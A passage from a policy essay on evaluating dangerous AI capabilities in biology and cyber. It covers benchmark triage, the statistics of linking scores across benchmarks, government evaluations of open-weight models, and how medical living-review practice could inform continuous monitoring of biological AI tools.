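The test also revealed a gap that experts might examine next. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name. They plan to write more detailed tests for gaps like this.

### Benchmark early, red-team often

In 2024 Barrett, Jackson and colleagues summed up this division of labour in the title of their BRACE framework, which begins "Benchmark Early and Red Team Often". Marshall and colleagues describe it as a strategy for evaluating dangerous capabilities before a model goes into use. Benchmarks suit the early stages because a developer can run them on every checkpoint and notice a dangerous skill during training. Experts can then examine the checkpoints where scores have jumped.

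Frequent red-teaming takes a lot of expert time. Giving each of BioTIER's 52 models the 22 hours that GPT-5.5 received would take 1,144 hours, or more than half a year of full-time work for one expert, not counting the write-up. In practice, evaluators have to use benchmark scores to decide where most of the red-teaming goes. It would still be wise to red-team a few models with unremarkable scores, since a benchmark can't detect a skill that its writers didn't think to test.

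Evaluators can save money on the benchmarks too. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, so testing a model that is clearly far below a threshold takes little computing time.

A low benchmark score can rule a model out of detailed assessment if the test covers something that any dangerous use would require. A model that fails basic questions about growing viruses, even with a good prompt and no refusals, is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. The experts can assess other models instead, at least until somebody fine-tunes this one or connects it to better tools.

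But a low score may not reflect a model's ability. Claude Opus 4 would score below 10% on the pathogen test mainly because it refuses. Scores also depend on how the test is set up. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model scored 5–10% lower on maths tests without a prompt that its developer supplied. An evaluator who tests 50 models with one standard prompt will underrate some of them.

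A test can also be too narrow. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, all based on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious result is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The strongest models did this on an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. But when the institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-run company. It does show that skipping the longer test because Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code in ExploitBench would have been a mistake.

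### Linking old tests to new ones

Models are approaching the maximum score on static biology tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the tasks in these tests no longer provide useful information about new models. Recent gains are concentrated in harder tasks, which theory suggests are relevant to real risks. Evaluators therefore have to keep replacing tests, and a score of 60% on this year's test is not equivalent to 60% on last year's.

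SecureBio deals with this on a public dashboard that covers nine companies' models over more than three years. It runs each test with identical settings for every model and combines the scores into a Bio Capabilities Index. The index uses the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general measure of how capable models are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

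Each model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply the test separates models near that point. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

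The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

In the following invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.1 and the 2024 model is set at 130 on the scale. Scores in brackets are the formula's predictions for tests a model did not take.

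| Model | Capability | Old test (difficulty 130) | New test (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 130 | 50% | (5%) |
| 2025 model | 150 | 88% | 27% |
| First 2026 model | 170 | (98%) | 73% |
| Second 2026 model | 180 | (99%) | 88% |

The old test is saturated for the two 2026 models. Their capabilities differ by 10 points, but their expected scores on the old test differ by about one percentage point, a difference that chance could easily hide. On the new test, their expected scores differ by 15 percentage points.

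The 2025 model is the only one that took both tests, so the whole comparison depends on it. Its 88% on the old test puts it at 150, 20 points above that test's difficulty. Its 27% on the new test puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 160. Without the 2025 model, the evaluators would know only that the 2024 model got 50% on one test and the first 2026 model got 73% on another. Those scores would be consistent with the new test being easy. If its difficulty were 120, the 2026 model would be at 130, no better than the 2024 model.

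A scale that relies on a single linking model is fragile. If some of the old test's questions had leaked into the 2025 model's training data and raised its score from 88% to 95%, its estimated capability would rise by nearly 10 points. The estimated difficulty of the new test and the estimated capabilities of both 2026 models would rise by the same amount. With ten linking models, one contaminated score would distort these estimates much less.

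The linking models also need scores away from the extremes. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, but a rise from 98.5% to 99.5% corresponds to 11. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Very hard tests have the same problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests because few models had done well on them yet.

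Real data have many gaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Evaluators help fill these gaps when they keep testing older models. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which uses a similar scale, GPT-4o from May 2024 has results on 17 measures dating from 2024 to 2026. An evaluator who introduces a new test should also run it on a few old models, even though those models are no longer a concern.

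Evaluators can sometimes keep using part of a saturated test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats a question as saturated if the three most capable reference models all get it right. It then estimates each model's capability from the remaining questions, keeping their difficulty values fixed so the results stay on the old scale.

None of this helps if the test conditions change. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives the same model 24%, and neither publication explains the difference. The difference is small, but a threshold of 23% would fall between the two scores.

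### A dangerous skill behind an average score

The formula assumes that one number describes a model, which Ho and colleagues say isn't true. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that used images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its domain.

This is a serious problem for triage. Suppose an index gives about equal weight to ten tests, and a model performs at level 150 on nine of them but at 170 on a test of growing dangerous viruses. Its index would be about 152, so anyone reading only the index would think the model slightly better than average, even though it was 20 points ahead on the one skill that mattered.

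Separate indexes for each field are a partial remedy. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes the difficulty and slope of each test from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only tests from one field, such as maths. CAISI, which uses a simpler formula without a slope, fits one scale for overall capability and another for hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a US model released in December 2025, but similar in hacking to one released in February 2026. The overall figure would have made GLM-5.2's hacking skills look about two months further behind than they were.

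SecureBio's index covers only biology, which is still a broad field. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint had the best virology score of any model SecureBio had tested, but three earlier OpenAI models outscored it on World Class Bio. A safer triage rule would send a model for detailed assessment if either its index or its score on any single hazardous test exceeded a limit, but this would raise more false alarms. If each of 12 tests had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, 46% of harmless models would be flagged at least once.

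The index also can't rank biological AI tools that don't answer questions, such as Evo 2. For general-purpose models that outscore every expert, it can still show which one is ahead, but it can no longer show how their abilities compare with human skill. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* calls assessing such models one of the field's most pressing problems.

### CAISI's choice of Chinese models

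CAISI's public evaluations have concentrated on open-weight models from China.

| Models | Released | Evaluation published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January, May and August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About six weeks for V3.1, eight months for R1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Dated 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
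| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |

The true delay for GLM-5.2 was probably longer, because the report quotes a share valuation from 17 July, 31 days after the release.

When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, it explained this focus by citing President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the agency to evaluate frontier models from China and to assess foreign models' adoption and the state of international competition. The choice therefore reflects rivalry between countries as well as the danger of particular models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates".

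Within that brief, CAISI seems to pick whichever Chinese model is strongest at the time. It called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model from a Chinese developer at its release, and later called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model from anywhere. Popularity can't have been decisive, because a month after release Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from the main model-sharing site as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point. Putting capability ahead of popularity is sensible for open-weight models, since a capable attacker needs to download the model only once.

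However, CAISI doesn't give a selection rule in its announcements. It doesn't say how much a model must improve on its predecessor to be evaluated, or how soon the results should follow. Its reports include US models such as GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss for comparison. An outsider can guess that the next leading Chinese model will get a report, but can't tell whether a smaller model with one unusual skill would.

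The delays reflect a choice between speed and depth. The GLM-5.2 report covers nine capability benchmarks, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but it came out when the weights were already public. The institutes published the Kimi K3 results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, when the company could still have held them back. To publish in time, they ran only a selection of hacking tests and estimated the model's place on the hacking scale from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. When a model's weights are about to be released, a rough result in seven days is probably worth more than a precise one in 31, because the weights can't be recalled afterwards.

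### UK AISI and the open-weight gap

UK AISI gives a different reason for watching similar models. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it says it tracks how far the most capable open-weight models trail the closed frontier at offensive hacking, because the gap gives advance notice of when a skill will be available without a closed developer's safeguards. This is a reason to follow the leading open models, but it doesn't determine which model to test next.

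The institute estimated the gap at 4–7 months in July 2026, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. Its December results fit that estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

The size of the gap depends on the test. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the July study also found a larger gap than the one on its narrow hacking tasks. Clark suspects that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well. An institute that relied only on narrow tests might therefore think an open model had caught up before it had.

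A measured gap also helps with planning. If a closed model shows a dangerous new skill in January and the gap is 4–7 months, open models should match it between May and August. The institute could prepare a detailed test for that skill by April and run it on each new leading open model, preferably before the developer publishes the weights.

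## The Risk Index Observatory and continuous monitoring

UK AISI's gap estimates help evaluators prepare for the next open general-purpose model. RAND plans to monitor biological AI tools through the Risk Index Observatory, its successor to the 2025 Global Risk Index.

### How the observatory would work

Automated web searches would look for new biological AI tools almost in real time. A language model specialised in the subject would make a preliminary judgement of each tool's risk from its technical description, and experts would then assess the most worrying tools. RAND plans to publish high-level summaries on a public website and to restrict more detailed dashboards and assessments to trusted government users.

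Suppose a university group posts a paper on a model that predicts how mutations change a virus. The search finds the paper within days. Because the group trained the tool on viral sequences and published the weights, the language model places it ahead of 30 new enzyme models in the queue. If the experts give it the highest rating, governments might get an alert that names the tool, while the public website might show only that the number of high-risk tools has risen by one. The public would still be unable to check individual ratings, as with the 2025 index.

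The searches can find a tool only after someone has described it publicly, and by then its weights may already be available. An alert would often come too late to affect the release, but it could still help companies that screen DNA orders, or a funder deciding whether to pay for the next version.

As part of the observatory, RAND also plans to offer developers a calculator that could influence their release decisions. Developers would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and the calculator would estimate the risk and point them to voluntary safeguards. A developer could enter the same model twice, once with open weights and once as a hosted service, to see how much the choice changes the estimated risk. A developer could also adjust the answers until the result looked acceptable, and RAND says the calculator will not function as a safety certificate. One way to test the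 calculator would be to enter the 57 tools that experts have already rated and count how often its results match their ratings.

### What existed by December 2026

RAND had the 2025 ratings, a project team and a published plan. In January 2026 Zakaria presented the observatory as future work, with separate strands for finding tools, assessing them, analysing trends and supporting users through briefings and the calculator. In August, RAND still described the observatory on its project page as in development, with automated searches to come "eventually".

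RAND does not appear to have launched the public website by early December. It has published no figures on how many new tools the searches find or how often the language model agrees with experts, so the case for the observatory still depends on its design. The team includes Allison Berke, first author of RAND's if-then framework, which could supply agreed responses to the observatory's alerts.

### NTI's half-yearly scans

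NTI already reviews the field regularly, with much less automation. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scans* describes a series of reports, published every six months, on what AI can do in biology and may be able to do within three years. Each scan draws on published work and about 10 to 20 experts, and a working group comments on the draft. NTI invites earlier participants back for continuity. The scans describe trends and don't rate individual tools, so they are more useful for deciding which capabilities to test for than which tools to assess.

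Even a regular review can be months old when it comes out. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026) drew on 21 experts who took part in late 2025, and NTI published it in March 2026. It doesn't mention RFdiffusion3, an open-source protein design tool that came out in December 2025 and is about ten times faster than its predecessor. The scans didn't cover the tool until the spring edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026).

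The spring scan covered developments up to about 1 April and reported "steady, incremental progress" in biological AI tools. Later that month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so Teran added a section on "step-changes" in the leading language models. The two descriptions are consistent because they concern different kinds of model, and the most striking change was in hacking. Without the added section, the scan would have missed the biggest news of the spring. Adding a dated section keeps a review useful and takes less work than redoing it.

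An assessment can become outdated within six months. Teran's winter scan gives the example of Boltz-1, an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. Boltz-1 came out six months after AlphaFold 3 with comparable capabilities, and its developers used a quarter of the training compute. An evaluator who had rated AlphaFold 3 as a restricted tool could have found an open equivalent in circulation by the next scan.

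### How quickly medical reviews go out of date

Medicine has better evidence on this problem than AI does. A systematic review collects all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, using a method fixed in advance. Researchers have published thousands of these reviews, which has let others measure how they go out of date.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published from 1995 to 2005. The median review included 13 studies and 2,663 participants. The team looked for signs that a review needed updating, such as new trials that changed the statistical significance of a main result, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or revealed a new harm.

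They found such a sign for 57 of the 100 reviews. The median time until one appeared was 5.5 years, but 23 reviews needed an update within two years and 15 within one. Seven were already out of date on the day of publication. Delays before publication help explain this. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews and found a median of 8.0 months between the last search for studies and publication.

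Reviews in cardiovascular medicine went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others, and reviews whose original studies disagreed did so at about twice the rate of those whose studies agreed. But no feature of a review reliably predicted whether it would need an update within two years. If the same is true of AI tools, evaluators can't reliably predict which ratings will go out of date fastest, and will have to watch for new evidence.

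Other studies suggest that most updates change little. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews that Cochrane, an international network for systematic reviews, published in 2010. By June 2017, 293 had an update, and 204 of these updates contained a statistical analysis of a main outcome. The conclusion changed in only 8 of the 204, and 111 had no new trials to add to that analysis. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites estimates that 3% to 9% of updates change results and conclusions, and warns that updating too often may waste resources.

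These findings are compatible with those of Shojania and colleagues, who counted many changes that fall short of a new conclusion and chose reviews directly relevant to clinical practice. But the estimated speed of ageing clearly depends on what counts as out of date. For AI tools, a practical definition would be that a rating is out of date when the correct rating would lead somebody to act differently. A move from Amber to Red would count, while a small gain on a benchmark usually wouldn't.

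### How many ratings would be out of date?

Nobody has measured how fast risk ratings of biological AI tools go out of date. For illustration, the following calculation assumes a half-life of 18 months, so half of the ratings are out of date 18 months after a review and three-quarters after three years. The rate of ageing, λ, is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life, or about 0.46 a year.

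After t years, the share of ratings that are still current is e^(−λt). If evaluators re-rate every tool once every T years, the average share out of date is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

The fraction is the average share of ratings that are current over the interval. This share starts at 100% on the day of a review and falls to e^(−λT) just before the next. Subtracting the average from 1 gives the average share that is out of date. The last column below shows the result of each interval for the 57 tools in the 2025 index.

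| Time between reviews | Average share out of date | Share out of date just before the next review | Ratings needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% | 60% | 29 |
| 1 year | 20% | 37% | 57 |
| 6 months | 11% | 21% | 114 |
| 3 months | 6% | 11% | 228 |

More frequent reviews soon bring diminishing returns. Reviewing every year instead of every two years keeps about eight more of the 57 ratings current, on average, and takes about 29 extra ratings a year. Reviewing quarterly instead of yearly keeps about another eight current but takes 171 extra ratings a year. In a quarterly review, nearly nine out of ten re-ratings would leave the rating unchanged.

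Publication delays also increase the share of ratings that are out of date. If readers get a half-yearly review four months after its authors gathered the evidence, the average share rises from 11% to 23%. A yearly review published immediately would average 20%, with half as many ratings. Evaluators who want more current ratings should therefore try to publish faster before they schedule more reviews.

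The formula assumes that ratings go out of date at a constant rate. This roughly matches the medical data. A half-life of 5.5 years implies that 12% of reviews would be out of date after one year and 22% after two, and Shojania and colleagues found 15% and 23%. The assumption may work less well for AI tools, because a single event can affect many ratings at once. If a new AI agent learned to operate 20 difficult tools the month after a yearly review, all 20 ratings could be wrong for the next 11 months.

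The formula also leaves out tools released since the last review, which have no rating. Epoch AI's database contains roughly 70 models for each of about 17 months of releases. At that rate, an average of about 420 models would be waiting for a first look under a yearly review, compared with about 105 under a quarterly one. Most would need only a quick check, but someone would still have to do it.

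RAND could measure the half-life of the ratings by re-rating the 57 finalists with the original method. If the half-life is 18 months, as assumed, about 25 of the ratings should have changed in the 15 months since publication. If only 10 had changed, the half-life would be about four and a half years, and a yearly review would leave 7% of ratings out of date on average. In that case, continuous monitoring of old tools would be hard to justify, and RAND could spend most of its effort finding new ones.

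### Living reviews

Medicine's version of continuous monitoring is the living systematic review. Its authors keep searching for new studies, often every month, and add important findings as they appear. Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026), in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*, distinguish it from an ordinary updated review, whose authors revise it occasionally but don't monitor the literature between revisions.

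F1000Research's *How to Publish* gives three conditions that favour a living review: the question is a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new evidence is likely to affect the conclusions. *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) adds that the process takes considerable resources. Tools that predict the properties of pathogens probably meet all three conditions, while a group of tools that predict whether drugs will dissolve probably meets none. An observatory could therefore check the second group once a year and use the time saved to assess pathogen tools.

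It also helps to decide in advance when to stop monitoring. Natarajan and colleagues suggest retiring a living review when the evidence has settled, when no important study has appeared for a long time, when the question has become less important, or when the team has lost its funding. Evaluators could stop monitoring a category of tools after several full reviews in a row have changed no ratings. They should leave the last ratings in place, with their dates, because people can still download an old open tool after experts have stopped following it.

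The routine work can be manageable. Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, studied six early projects. Each month, the teams screened between 3 and 300 new papers per review, and each review took between 5 minutes and 32 hours of its authors' time, at most less than one person's working week. But each project covered a narrow subject, five of the six had some money for staff, and only one team formally republished a review during the study. An observatory that covers eight categories of tool and rates each new one would have much more to do.

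Continuous monitoring has proved harder to sustain than to start. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 living reviews, most of which began in 2020 or 2021. By June 2023, 13 had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and only four had been updated more than once. Six reviews were due to be updated every four to six months, but only one of them kept to its schedule.

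De Silva and colleagues also checked 16 reviews of treatments and prevention against a separate list of trials. The reviews had dealt with 118 relevant trials but were missing another 119. Review authors blamed lost funding, the burden of screening papers, fading commitment as normal work resumed, and editorial delays. Cochrane had published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted afterwards.

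The review authors whom De Silva and colleagues interviewed generally believed that their conclusions still held, and some treatments no longer mattered to doctors. Readers could not easily learn this because the website gave authors no simple way to report that they had checked for new evidence or retired a review. The researchers call reviews that are living in name only "zombie" reviews.

The problem extends beyond the living reviews that many teams started in a hurry during the pandemic. Akl, El Khoury and colleagues (2023), in *The life and death of living systematic reviews*, surveyed 76 living reviews, 63% of them about COVID-19. Natarajan and colleagues report that, among those with a set schedule, 42% had gone more than three times their planned interval without an update. For a series like NTI's, that would mean a gap of more than 18 months. None of the surveyed reviews carried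 a notice that its authors had retired it.

Some teams did keep their reviews current. The Pan American Health Organization began a living review of COVID-19 treatments in April 2020 with 18 treatments and 44 studies. After 48 updates, it covered 305 treatments and 924 randomised trials. A large organisation with a continuing duty to advise governments may be better placed to do such work than a group of volunteers. This favours the observatory, since RAND plans to serve governments, but only while the observatory has funding.

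### One-off reviews or continuous monitoring

A one-off review is better than continuous monitoring for comparing tools. The same experts can apply one method to every tool at about the same time, so a difference between two ratings probably reflects a difference between the tools. The experts can also give the work their full attention for a few months, and a funder knows the cost in advance. If a government wants to know what share of leading tools is dangerous, it should commission a one-off review. The review is much less useful for assessing new tools that appear after it is finished.

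Monitoring can respond within weeks, but only if experts keep up with the searches. Suppose the automated triage sends them 12 tools a month and they have time to rate eight. After a year, 48 tools are waiting, and adding more searches would make the backlog worse. A backlog of this kind forced NIST to stop analysing every software flaw.

Automated triage can also waste the experts' time. Natarajan and colleagues describe a survey of 34 automated and semi-automated tools for living reviews. On average, the tools found about 96% of the relevant documents, but the share of their selections that were relevant ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2%, an expert would have to read 500 documents for each relevant one. Only one of the 34 tools helped with publishing an update, so a team could search much faster and still be slow to publish its findings.

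An observatory that used a single automated search would probably miss many tools. When three groups combined their evidence on treatments for long COVID, only about a quarter of the trials had appeared in all three searches. Experts and a targeted search supplied about a fifth of the tools in the 2025 index, so RAND would benefit from continuing to ask experts after it automates the rest of the search.

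It is also hard to keep standards the same from month to month. In a living review of psoriasis treatments, researchers replaced the original method of judging bias in trials with its revised version. The trials hadn't changed, but 45% of those assessed for one outcome moved to a different category of bias, as did 60% of those assessed for serious side effects. An observatory could have the same problem whenever it updated the language model that does the triage. With each update, the old and new versions would both need to rate a shared set of tools.

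Frequent re-rating can also change a tool's rating by chance. If each reassessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly moving a tool over a threshold, a tool assessed eight times in two years has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Natarajan and colleagues describe a similar problem in living reviews, where repeated statistical tests make a false positive more likely. An evaluator could require a second expert to confirm any change that would lead to restrictions on a tool.

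People expect a dashboard to be current, so one that is abandoned when funding runs out is more misleading than a one-off review, which remains accurate as of its date. The simplest protection is to show, beside every rating, the dates when somebody last assessed the tool and last looked for new evidence about it.

### Combining the two

A mixed design uses frequent, light scans to decide which ratings need attention, and a periodic full review to catch what the scans missed. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes how medical researchers used this kind of scanning. They checked 24 reviews between June 2011 and November 2012 and gave each a priority for updating, so that most of the effort of a full update could go to the reviews that needed it.

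Light scanning doesn't have to find every new paper. In tests on medical reviews, two quick searches together found most of the important new evidence and returned a median of only 71 new records per review. Putting the work off can leave far more to screen. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* describes a team that returned to a review of pain research in animals after three years and found 11,000 new publications to screen.

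A monthly scan of biological AI tools could look for events such as newly released weights or a successful laboratory test of a tool's designs, and refer any affected tool to an expert. A new general-purpose agent should trigger a check of several tools at once, since it could change many ratings in the same week.

The earlier illustration shows how much expert work this might save. Suppose the scan catches 80% of the changes that matter, experts re-rate the affected tools within a month, and a yearly review of all 57 tools catches the rest. On average, about 7% of ratings would be out of date, close to the 6% for a quarterly review. Even if half of the alerts were false alarms, the experts would make about 100 ratings a year, compared with 228 for the quarterly review. If the scan caught only 40% of changes, about 13% of ratings would be out of date, still better than with a yearly review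 alone.

The yearly review would also show how well the scan was working. If the review changed 15 ratings and the scan had flagged none of those tools, the evaluators would know they were watching for the wrong events. They should include in the review some tools that the triage had rejected, rate every tool by the same method, and publish the results as a dated edition that people can compare with the previous one.

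Between editions, readers need to know that somebody is still checking the ratings. De Silva and colleagues recommend the practice of *Annals of Internal Medicine*. During the pandemic, the journal published short alerts when new evidence left a review's conclusions unchanged and major updates when it changed them. An observatory could similarly publish a monthly notice listing the ratings it has checked, even when none has changed.

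An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. Several experts told Teran for the spring scan that the field had concentrated on producing test results without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Without that decision, officials may spend the time gained from a faster warning disagreeing about what to do. The if-then thresholds that RAND published in December could help if governments adopt them before the first alert.
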